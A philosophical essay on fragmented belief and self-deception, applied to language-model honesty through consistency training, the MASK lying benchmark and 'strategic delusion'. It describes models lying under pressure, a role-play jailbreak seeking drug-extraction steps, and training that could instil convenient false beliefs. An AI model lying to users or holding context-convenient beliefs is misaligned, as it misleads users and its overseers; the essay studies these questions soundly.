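This suggests that consistency training favours stable beliefs over true ones. Under Bendaña and Mandelbaum's Merge principle, the mind drops the weaker of two conflicting beliefs, and in a language model the weaker belief may only be the less frequent one.

### Differences worth keeping

A model's answers should sometimes differ between contexts. A model asked in Korean about New Year food may rightly answer differently from one asked in Spanish, and a good argument from a user should sometimes change its mind. Imran and colleagues used an argument for a wrong option as their training cue. Training a model to answer as if it had not read the argument makes sense only because they had made sure the argument was bad.

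Irpan and colleagues accept that their methods might teach a model to ignore too much, and the drop in Gemini's answers to harmless requests looks like an example. In a subtler case from their transcripts, a user tried to jailbreak Gemini by asking it to play a boastful expert who never turns down a question, then requested instructions for extracting a drug ingredient. The model trained to match outputs dropped the role and refused. The model trained to match activations stayed in character and bragged, but still gave no instructions. The jailbreak didn't change what either model would reveal, but only the second model kept the manner the user had asked for.

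Rate matching requires researchers to choose explicitly which behaviour should stay constant, and lets them leave everything else free to vary. That choice is easier for some properties than for others. A model should give an engineer and a tourist the same year for a bridge's opening, but not the same amount of detail about its foundations.

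## Does fragmentation dissolve the paradoxes of self-deception?

The conflicts that consistency training tries to remove benefit nobody, but in some human conflicts, one of the two beliefs is something the person wants to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes a student, Ellen, who says that she is doing well in biology. She never looks at her test results, rushes off when her teacher tries to talk to her, and ignores an email from the teacher, titled "your class performance", that she dreads opening. She seems to believe that she is doing well and also to know that she isn't.

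### Two paradoxes

The paradoxes arise when philosophers take the word "self-deception" literally. Typically, when one person deceives another, the deceiver believes that a claim is false and intentionally gets the victim to believe it. If Ellen does this to herself, she is both deceiver and victim. In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) distinguishes two resulting puzzles.

The static puzzle concerns Ellen's state of mind. As the deceiver, she believes that she is doing badly, and as the victim, she believes that she is doing well. She would then believe a claim and its negation at the same time, which seems impossible.

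The dynamic puzzle is how Ellen could get into that state. To carry out a plan to deceive herself, she has to know what she is doing. But a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it, and she can't hide the plan from herself. A minority of philosophers have concluded that self-deception cannot happen.

### How fragments remove the static puzzle

Let p be the claim that Ellen is doing well. The static puzzle depends on an argument with four steps:

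1. Ellen believes p.
2. Ellen believes not-p.
3. Therefore Ellen believes (p and not-p).
4. Nobody can believe an obvious contradiction.

The third step assumes that anyone who holds two beliefs also believes their conjunction. Lewis had already rejected this assumption to explain his own beliefs about Princeton. If one of Ellen's fragments contains p and another contains not-p, the first two steps are true and the third is false, because no fragment contains both claims.

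A shorter argument leads to the same problem. If Ellen believes not-p, then she doesn't believe p, so anyone who says she believes both has contradicted himself. Fragmentation blocks this argument too, because a belief in one fragment does not remove its opposite from another. Donald Davidson made both points using the example of a man who believes that he is bald and also believes that he is not. In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he argues that nothing the man could say or do would be good evidence that he believed he was both bald and not bald. We can still have good evidence for each belief separately.

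On Elga and Rayo's theory, the argument does not get past its first step. Ellen's access table would look like this:

| Elicitation condition | Information that guides Ellen |
|---|---|
| A friend asks how biology is going | She is doing well |
| Her teacher sends an email about her performance | She is doing badly |

Ellen has no clear belief either way, like the witness who gives two descriptions of a criminal, so she doesn't have two conflicting beliefs. Some philosophers similarly say, without using tables, that self-deceivers are in between believing and not believing.

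Fragments have an advantage over other ways of dividing the mind. The philosopher Talbott asked that explanations of self-deception use only "innocent" divisions, the ones we already need to explain ordinary behaviour. Fragments qualify because Lewis needed them to explain how he gave directions.

### Davidson's boundary and Pears's agents

Davidson considered a harder kind of self-deception, in which a man believes that he is not bald because he believes that he is bald. The evidence inclines him to think that he is losing his hair, which causes him to look for contrary evidence and play down the rest. Eventually he is more inclined than not to believe that he has plenty of hair, although his evidence as a whole still points the other way.

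Davidson calls this kind of error "weakness of the warrant". It requires someone to judge that the evidence favours a claim and still not accept it, so failing to see what the evidence supports does not count. He once hired a guide in a Kenyan national park and assumed the guide was a man, although the guide had a high voice, wore a skirt and was named Helen. He says this was stupid but not self-deception, because it had never occurred to him that the guide might be a woman.

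If the unwelcome belief sustains the welcome one, both have to be active at the same time. This is a problem for fragments that take turns, as Lewis's did. If the fragment containing not-p is inactive whenever Ellen says that she is doing well, it can't be what makes her say so. If it is active, something else has to keep the two beliefs separate.

Davidson's solution relies on a difference between causes and reasons. Normally, when one belief causes another, it is also a reason for it. But the belief that one is bald can cause the belief that one is not, without being a reason for it. Davidson proposes that causes that are not reasons operate across a boundary between partly independent structures in the mind, each with its own beliefs, desires and memories. He took the general idea from Freud. This is a stronger division than Lewis needed, since his Nassau Street example does not require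 one fragment to act on another.

David Pears divided the mind more deeply, treating the part that does the deceiving as a separate centre of agency. That answers the dynamic puzzle directly, because the part that forms the false belief does not know about the deceiving part's plan.

The objection to Pears's account is that it turns self-deception into one agent deceiving another. If part of Ellen has its own beliefs and plans and tricks the rest of her, it is no longer clear that she has deceived herself, or whether she or the part is responsible. And if the part is enough like a person to deceive, it should be able to deceive itself, and would then need parts of its own. Davidson knew the general worry, which he described as turning each part into "a little woman, man, or child", but he denied that the boundary he drew within the mind creates separate agents. According to the Internet Encyclopedia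 of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, he compared the self-deceiver's mind to a brain after a lobotomy, perhaps a self-inflicted one.

In some cases, time can separate the deceiver from the deceived, as a boundary between fragments would. Mele imagines a forgetful prankster, Ike, who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class, knowing that this is false and expecting to forget. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. Ike deceives himself as planned without ever holding contradictory beliefs. But people like Ellen do not seem to plan their self-deception and wait to forget, so the case shows only that intentional self-deception is possible.

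### What fragments leave open

Fragments explain how Ellen's two beliefs can coexist, but not why they persist. Lewis changed his mind as soon as he noticed that his beliefs conflicted, but Ellen doesn't notice her conflict because she avoids the occasions when she would. A commentary published with Mele's article describes an eight-year-old boy who covers his ears, yells and runs out of the room when his older brother starts to tell him that his pet rabbit has died. The boy goes on believing that the rabbit is alive because he acts to protect that belief, and the theory of fragments doesn't explain why anyone would do that. Norby's charge that fragments only redescribe behaviour is more serious here than it was for Lewis, since Ellen's access table records that she doesn't open the email, which is what we wanted to explain.

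The theory also doesn't predict which belief will prevail. An access table could just as easily describe a student who tells everyone that she is failing but happily opens every email from her teacher. A fragmentationist's best answer is Bendaña and Mandelbaum's multiple resistance thesis, on which flattering beliefs about oneself are hard to dislodge because they have copies in many fragments. This might explain why Ellen keeps thinking that she is clever, but it works less well for new beliefs. In Mele's example, Don reads the referees' reports on his newly rejected article and decides that the referees misunderstood it, a belief that has had no time to spread through his mind. And if the number of copies protects a belief, an old and unwelcome belief should be just as hard to give up.

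People also don't always favour the belief they want to be true. Some jealous husbands become convinced on very little evidence that their wives are unfaithful, though they want this to be false. So a theory of self-deception has to explain how motives affect belief in these husbands as well as in Ellen.

### Does self-deception need two beliefs?

Mele offers such an account, which does not require contradictory beliefs. He gives four conditions that are together enough for someone to deceive themselves into a belief: the belief is false, the person's motives bias how they treat the relevant evidence, this biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way, and the person's evidence supports the opposite more strongly. Don meets all four. He wanted the rejection to be a mistake, so he misread the criticisms, and when he reread them some weeks later he saw that they were right. He never held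 contradictory beliefs or planned to mislead himself, so neither puzzle arises on this account.

In a 1987 experiment by Ziva Kunda that Mele cites as evidence, 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease linked to breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among men, whom the article did not threaten, the difference was much smaller and went the other way. When the article described milder dangers, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were as convinced as the other women. The same evidence therefore persuaded people less when they had more to lose by accepting it. We have no reason to think the sceptical women first believed the article and then hid the belief from themselves.

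Ellen's dread is harder for Mele to explain, but he can reply that she may believe she is doing well and also think there is a significant chance that she is not. A credence of 0.7 that she is doing well leaves a 0.3 chance of bad news, which is enough to make an email frightening. A table with a single row would then explain both what she says and what she avoids.

Fragments are worth adding only if no single credence fits a person's behavior. Suppose Ellen tells her friends she would bet her savings on passing her exam, but in the same week pays for a resit that would be worth the money only if she expected to fail. Philosophers who think self-deception involves knowing the truth have cases like this in mind. Mele's defenders answer that someone who knows the truth but avoids thinking about it is not really deceived. If they are right, the cases that fragments explain best are the ones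 that least resemble deception.

Mele's account also better explains which belief a person ends up with. He proposes that people weigh how bad each possible mistake would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Josh, who would hate to give up his favourite chocolate because he wrongly thought that exploited farmers had produced it, so he needs a lot of evidence before he will believe that they did. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation and could lose his credibility, he would look at the same evidence more critically. The proposal also fits the jealous husband, if he most fears being made a fool of. It does not explain every case, since people with the same stakes sometimes deceive themselves and sometimes don't, but it predicts that the bias should change when the stakes change, which fragments alone do not predict.

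### Experiments on holding both beliefs

Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim defined self-deception as holding two contradictory beliefs at the same time while being unaware of one of them, with a motive determining which one. They tried to show that people do this. In their 1979 study, people listened to recordings of voices and said whether each voice was their own. Some wrongly said that their own voice was somebody else's, while their bodies responded as they do when people recognise themselves, for instance with changes in the electrical properties of the skin. Gur and Sackeim took the answer as evidence of one belief and the bodily response as evidence of the other.

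Mele doubts that the skin response shows a belief. The body may react to a familiar sound before the person recognises it, even unconsciously. Douglas and Gibbins found similar responses in 1983 when people heard the voices of acquaintances, so the reaction may show only that the voice was familiar. A person can consistently believe that a voice is familiar and that it is not their own. Mele notes that Sackeim later accepted that the responses might not show belief.

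In their reply to Mele, Sackeim and Gur object that if only what people say counts as evidence of belief, nobody could ever test for an unconscious one. The objection is fair, but other behaviour could count too. For example, if the people who denied that a voice was their own had then bet that it was, a second belief would explain the bet much better than it explains a change in skin conductance.

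Their other objection is stronger. They ask how anyone can know which thoughts to avoid without recognising where those thoughts lead. Part of the answer is that a claim can threaten people before they believe it. The women in Kunda's study could see that the article would be bad news if true, and this gave them a motive to look for flaws in it. The boy with the rabbit only had to suspect what his brother was about to say.

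George Quattrone and Amos Tversky published the other well-known experiment in 1984. Participants held a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer bear it. Quattrone and Tversky then told some that higher tolerance on a second attempt was a sign of a healthy heart, and told others that lower tolerance was. The results gave considerable evidence that participants tried to shift their tolerance the second time, but most denied it. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many believed they had not tried to change the result and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had.

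Mele accepts that people tried and that most of the denials were sincere. He rejects the second belief because it explains nothing further. We can explain the shift by supposing only that people wanted a healthy heart and thought a change in tolerance would be a sign of one. A motive can lead someone to act without their believing, at any level, that it is doing so. Mele compares the participants to a woman who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love, but thinks her only reason is that she wants to be a lawyer. The participants may even have had a good reason to deny trying, since most people think they can't control their pain threshold.

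Neither experiment supports the view that belief is fragmented. Gur and Sackeim took both measurements at the same moment, so the circumstances didn't change between the two supposed beliefs. In the cold-water study, participants may not have had the second belief at all. That study is much better evidence that motives bias what people do and what they say about it than it is evidence of fragmentation.

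### Could a language model deceive itself?

Conflicting answers do not show that a model is deceiving itself, just as Lewis's conflicting beliefs about Princeton did not show that he was. Sommer and Lombrozo found that people contradict themselves about whales with no motive to do so, and a model that dates a bridge to 1931 in one wording and 1947 in another may be doing the same. Nothing makes one date convenient for the model and keeps the other out of consideration. Gemini's arguments about the Ajay River look like rationalisation, but its tendency to answer No is not a motive for self-deception.

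It is uncertain whether a model could have a motive at all. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, goals or intentions. This is less of an obstacle on Mele's account, which requires no intention to deceive but does require something that biases the treatment of evidence towards one conclusion. Training could in principle create such a bias by rewarding the convenient answer whether or not it is true.

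The following test is original to this reference, but its design borrows from Kunda and the cold-water experiment. Suppose a developer makes two copies of a model that writes programs. In training, one copy earns a reward whenever it reports that its program works, and the other whenever it reports a fault, whether or not the report is true. Both copies then receive the same test log for a program, with mixed results. The original model, which was trained with neither reward, estimates a 50% chance that the program works.

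| Result after training | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Both copies still say about 50% | The rewards had no effect on this judgment |
| The first tells users 80% and the second 20%, but both rely on the program equally in later work | The copies have learned what to report, as a liar or a salesman might |
| The copies also rely on the program to different degrees, but respond alike to new evidence | Training has given at least one of them a false belief |
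| Each copy also gives more weight to new evidence that favours its rewarded answer | The copies treat evidence with a bias, as Mele's account requires |

Only the last result resembles self-deception. A model that merely absorbed a falsehood in training is more like a person who grew up on propaganda, and its developer has deceived it. To deceive itself, a model has to contribute to its own false belief, for instance by explaining away a failed test that it would have taken seriously if the reward had favored the opposite conclusion.

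Even the last result would not show divided belief. The model would also need to have the better estimate available in some conditions, such as when asked about the program in a form that training never rewarded. Researchers could then put the two estimates side by side, and an ordinary conflict should tend to disappear, as Lewis's did. If the model instead found reasons to dismiss the unrewarded estimate, and did this only on subjects where training had rewarded one answer, the reward would be playing the same role as Ellen's avoidance of her teacher.

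The closest result described so far comes from Imran and colleagues, whose models learned from consistency training not to mention a cue that had decided their answer. The models resemble the cold-water participants, whose motive affected what they did but did not appear in their account of it. Mele's argument applies here too, because the models need not have represented anywhere in the network that the cue had influenced them. Their failure to mention it is therefore not evidence of a hidden belief.

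*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers's theory of self-deception to AI agents. Trivers holds that people evolved to deceive themselves because those who don't know they are lying show fewer signs of it, such as sweaty palms. The paper warns that an AI designed to assert only what it believes could still mislead people by deceiving itself, because it would accurately report false beliefs. Such an AI would meet a standard of honesty that requires only that speakers believe what they say.

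Mele points out that Trivers's theory works better without a hidden true belief, since an unconscious belief might itself produce telltale signs of deception, such as sweaty palms. For a model, the equivalent signs are whatever a probe can detect in its activations. A probe might find the better estimate if a self-deceived model kept it in another fragment. But if the bias had shaped the model's judgment from the start, there would be no better estimate to find, and researchers would have to judge the program themselves from the test log.

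## What would honesty require of a speaker with fragmented beliefs?

By the ordinary standard, a speaker is sincere if she asserts only what she believes at the time. Her sincerity doesn't depend on whether what she says is true. This standard assumes that she has one opinion on the matter, but a speaker with fragmented beliefs may have several.

Suppose the model that dates a bridge to 1931 in some conversations but not in others has the same credences as the agent that lost money to the dealer. Its credence that the bridge opened in 1931 is 0.9 when someone asks for the date and 0.2 when someone asks it to verify that date. Suppose also that its credence is 0.8 when the question is in French, and 0.3 both when it plans repairs to the bridge and when it works out whether the bridge was in use in 1940. If it considered all these answers together, its credence would be 0.6. For simplicity,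 each condition has its own fragment, and the model believes any claim to which it assigns a credence above 0.5.

The ordinary standard then has at least five readings, which differ in what an assertion has to match:

| What the assertion has to match | "It opened in 1931", when asked for the date | "No, it didn't", when asked to verify 1931 | "Yes, it did", when asked to verify 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|
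| The fragment in use | Sincere (0.9) | Sincere (0.8) | Insincere (0.2) |
| Any fragment | Sincere | Sincere | Sincere |
| Most fragments | Insincere (2 of 5) | Sincere (3 of 5) | Insincere (2 of 5) |
| The fragment used for action | Insincere (0.3) | Sincere (0.7) | Insincere (0.3) |
| The answer after co-activation | Sincere (0.6) | Insincere (0.4) | Sincere (0.6) |

### Problems with the rival readings

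The any-fragment reading follows Lewis's own rule for belief. If Lewis, on the train, had tried to mislead a stranger by telling him that Nassau Street runs east-west, he would have been lying, because the fragment guiding him at that moment implied that it runs north-south. The any-fragment reading would still count him as sincere, because another of his fragments contained what he said.

Counting fragments avoids that result, but the count depends on how finely a theorist divides the conditions. In the table, two of the five conditions favour 1931. If the theorist lists four English wordings of the open question separately, five of eight favour it, and the model's first answer counts as sincere although the model hasn't changed. Elga and Rayo let theorists choose the division that gives the most useful description, but a speaker's honesty shouldn't depend on that choice.

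Requiring a speaker's words to match the fragment that guides her actions has more appeal, because people often test sincerity by asking whether a speaker would bet on what she says. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, expect a good method of ascribing beliefs to an AI system to predict what it does when it acts competently. But Elga and Rayo's cyclist, who steers one way and describes steering another, is only mistaken about how she rides, so it would be unfair to call her insincere. A model also acts in many conditions, and it may not use the same fragment in all of them.

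On the co-activation reading, honesty requires speakers to give their considered opinion. Lewis would then have been insincere every time he told someone that Nassau Street ran east-west, because he would have given a different answer if he had noticed the conflict in his beliefs. We would normally say that he was sincere but wrong.

### Moore's paradox

Another argument against the any-fragment reading starts from G. E. Moore's 1942 observation that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves may be true, since it often rains without the speaker knowing. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao et al., 2026) gives the usual explanation that anyone who asserts something represents herself as believing it at the time, so the second half denies the belief that the first half conveyed.

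If support from any fragment were enough for sincerity, the model could sincerely say "The bridge opened in 1931, but I don't believe that it did", with a different fragment supporting each half. The fragment-in-use reading rules this out because no single fragment supports both halves. However, a fragmented model can still assert each half in a separate conversation, and neither listener will notice the conflict.

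Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models understand what makes sentences like "p, but I don't believe that" odd. They built sentences from 200 everyday claims, such as that a side gate is closed, and asked eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5 to judge whether a speaker named Robin made sense. Like people, the models generally accepted the odd sentences more often than outright contradictions and less often than ordinary sentences. Rewording the odd sentences did not make the models accept them more often.

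The oddness should disappear when the speaker is not asserting anything. In one version, a teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet and comment on it. She reads "The side gate is closed" and adds that she doesn't believe it. This setting raised acceptance by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they did not. It raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively, so most models were responding to the change from asserting to reading.

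The researchers then tested what standard the models apply to a speaker. They described twelve situations involving Robin and had each model rate how likely she was to make each of four remarks. In one situation, she has engineering evidence that a skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't. Nearly all the models predicted that she would say it is not safe. Most models' ratings fitted the norm "assert what you believe" better than the norm "assert what your evidence supports".

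The models did not apply this norm when they interpreted what Robin said. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models, and Haiku, had ruled out her saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that it is" in that situation. But when they were given the sentence and asked which situations could lead her to say it, they included that one. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned first. The Qwen models and Haiku also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, which suggests that they were recalling a rule about the paradox. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

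This is a small case of information being available for one purpose but not another. All the questions were about Robin, so the results don't show whether the models assert only what they themselves believe. A model could apply the norm of sincerity to a character and still break it in its own assertions.

### The convenient fragment

A strong argument for the fragment-in-use reading is that it requires only what the speaker can deliver. On the street, Lewis could not consult beliefs that came to mind only on the train. Similarly, a model usually has no record of its answers in other conversations. The reading also fits Elga and Rayo's rule that a choice is rational if it is best according to the row in use, since making an assertion is a choice.

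Sincerity is a weak standard of honesty when the context activates the belief fragment that suits the speaker. Suppose a company trains a model to sell cars. The model's credence that the battery is safe is 0.95 when a customer asks about it, but 0.1 when an engineer asks for a maintenance plan. The model is sincere every time it reassures a customer, and it will remain sincere even if batteries keep catching fire.

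Evans and colleagues foresaw this in 2021 and called it strategic delusion. If training rewards a system both for honesty and for making a false statement, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. They thought the problem would be especially easy to create if a system's beliefs could be changed temporarily, on demand. A developer could then deploy the system where its false beliefs would mislead users most and hamper its work least. Fragmented beliefs would provide this arrangement even without a plan or motive.

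The fragment-in-use reading is still the best account of what makes a particular statement a lie. But honesty has to cover more than lies, because no inspection of the car model while it speaks to a customer would reveal the problem. Someone has to compare its answers across conditions to find it.

### How MASK decides what a model believes

One well-known test of honesty, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), does compare them. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A human-written pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. The researchers also ask the model about the same claim neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if it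 is a yes-or-no claim.

A second language model then determines what each reply commits the first model to. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a statement that contradicts them under pressure counts as a lie. If the neutral answers disagree, Ren and colleagues record the model as having no belief, so it cannot have lied. Elga and Rayo reach the same conclusion about the witness.

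Among the well-known models of early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Larger models knew more facts but were not more honest. The headline score is the share of examples in which the model did not lie, so a model can score well by having no consistent belief. The very small Llama 3.2 1B scored better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it lied in only 13.1% of examples, but it was openly honest in just 13.9%, compared with Claude's 47.6%. In the remaining 73%, it evaded the question, refused or had no consistent belief. Ren and colleagues recognised this problem and also calculated scores without the no-belief cases. Larger models still lied more often, though the relationship was weaker.

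The three repeated questions mainly detect random variation, because their form never changes. Suppose the bridge model answers in proportion to its credences and all three neutral questions open the fragment with a credence of 0.9. The three answers will agree about 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³). If two indirect questions both open the fragment with a credence of 0.2, all five answers will agree only about 3% of the time. MASK would therefore usually credit the model with a belief if it used only the neutral questions, but almost never if it used all five. MASK includes no indirect questions about numerical claims, such as the poverty rate itself, so it would miss a conflict between two forms of question.

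MASK does catch the car model. It treats whatever a model answers without pressure as the model's belief, so an answer from a convenient fragment that was active only under pressure would count as a lie. But an answer would also count as a lie if the change of fragment was innocent. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that offer new evidence, which keeps ordinary changes of mind from being counted as lies, but not innocent changes of fragment. They also followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question that removed the pressure, and its admissions of lying agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases. That supports their method in general, though a fragmented model might also retract its earlier answer once the pressure was gone.

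### Judging statements by their truth

Evans and colleagues proposed avoiding the question of belief. Their two standards are simple conditionals:

- Honest: if the system states S, it believes S.
- Truthful: if the system states S, S is true.

For a fragmented speaker, the first definition is incomplete until it specifies the condition in which the system has to believe S. The second definition doesn't need this. If the bridge opened in 1931, then whatever the access table looks like, "It opened in 1931" is truthful and "No, it didn't" is not. The system can still be sincere in giving either answer.

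It would be unfair to penalise a system for an error it could not have avoided. Evans and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Whether a falsehood is negligent depends partly on what information the system had access to, and fragmentation makes "access" ambiguous. When someone asks the bridge model for the date, its doubts about 1931 are inaccessible in Elga and Rayo's sense, but one more question would bring them out. If the date is wrong, the answer seems negligent.

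This amounts to a duty to check, and its value depends on how good the checks are. Suppose 80 of every 100 dates a model gives are right, and its check rejects 70% of the wrong ones but also 30% of the right ones. It will reject 14 wrong dates and 24 right ones. If it withholds all of these, 56 of the remaining 62 dates will be right, so its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. That may be worth losing 24 right dates when a mistake would be dangerous. Otherwise, the model would do better to give the rejected dates with less confidence, since 63% of them are right. A check can also be much less reliable than the original answer, as with the small models that added correctly but approved wrong sums.

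Users can do some of the checking. Evans and colleagues suggest asking a truthful system follow-up questions, such as whether a neutral third party would find its last statement misleading. This works less well on a fragmented system, because a follow-up in the same conversation may draw on the same fragment as the original statement.

### The developers' own definitions

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) defines honesty in terms of belief by saying that Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true". It exempts performative assertions, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view, so playing a role or writing a persuasive essay on request is not lying. The rule does not specify which belief counts when a model's answers conflict, and the bridge model could give both of its answers without breaking it.

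Other parts of the document set a stricter standard. Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and Anthropic describes honesty as partly tracking the truth and "refusing to deceive yourself", which comes close to a duty to check. Claude's final answer should also not contradict its completed reasoning. If it doubts the date while reasoning, it should not state 1931 flatly. This rule requires consistency only within one reply, so it has no effect if the doubt never comes up. Anthropic also counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. So a model can't meet the standard by hedging everything, though it may hedge when it is uncertain.

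OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets a strict standard against lying. In one example, a hidden instruction forbids the model to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether its instructions include that word. The model should decline to answer, because "No" would be a lie and "Yes" would reveal confidential information. It may lie only as a last resort, when even a refusal would reveal the secret. Here the relevant fact is in the prompt, so the model has it available when it answers, which may not be true of something it learned in training.

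Another of OpenAI's examples suggests how a model could handle a conflict it knows about. A developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the Sun in miles. The model should say it can't answer in miles before giving kilometres, because silently switching units would mislead the user. The bridge model could similarly say that it would give 1931 as the date but tends to reject that date when asked to check it. This avoids Moore's absurdity because it reports a tendency instead of asserting the date.

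A model can disclose an inconsistency only if it knows about it. In a new conversation it usually won't, unless it checks or its developer has put a warning in its instructions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced a new Model Spec section in August 2026, titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A warning that a model's answers on some subject change with the form of the question would fit under that title.

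### The trainer's responsibility

Evans and colleagues compare a complex AI system to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats a claim that her colleagues know is false. She has not lied, but we might say that the company has. They argue that such a case might not violate a standard of honesty, because nobody said anything they did not believe. Under a standard of truthfulness, the developer could be held responsible if the system as a whole could clearly have avoided the falsehood.

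One proposal would divide responsibility for a falsehood according to its cause. Developers should answer for systems that do not reliably aim at truth, and deployers should answer for instructing them to mislead. If the system relied on misleading information from elsewhere, there was probably no negligence and nobody should face a penalty. Responsibility for a conflict between belief fragments usually belongs with the developer, who chose the training and can check for such conflicts before release by asking the same question in many forms.

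Developers do not claim in their own documents to have met their standards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a framework for how OpenAI's models should behave, and partly as a target for training and evaluation, not a claim that they already behave that way. This is reasonable for a company that is still discovering how its models fall short. It would be a poor excuse for the company that sells cars if its engineers had compared the model's answers to customers with its maintenance plans and released the model anyway. The company would be deceiving its customers, even though the model believed every reassurance it gave them.
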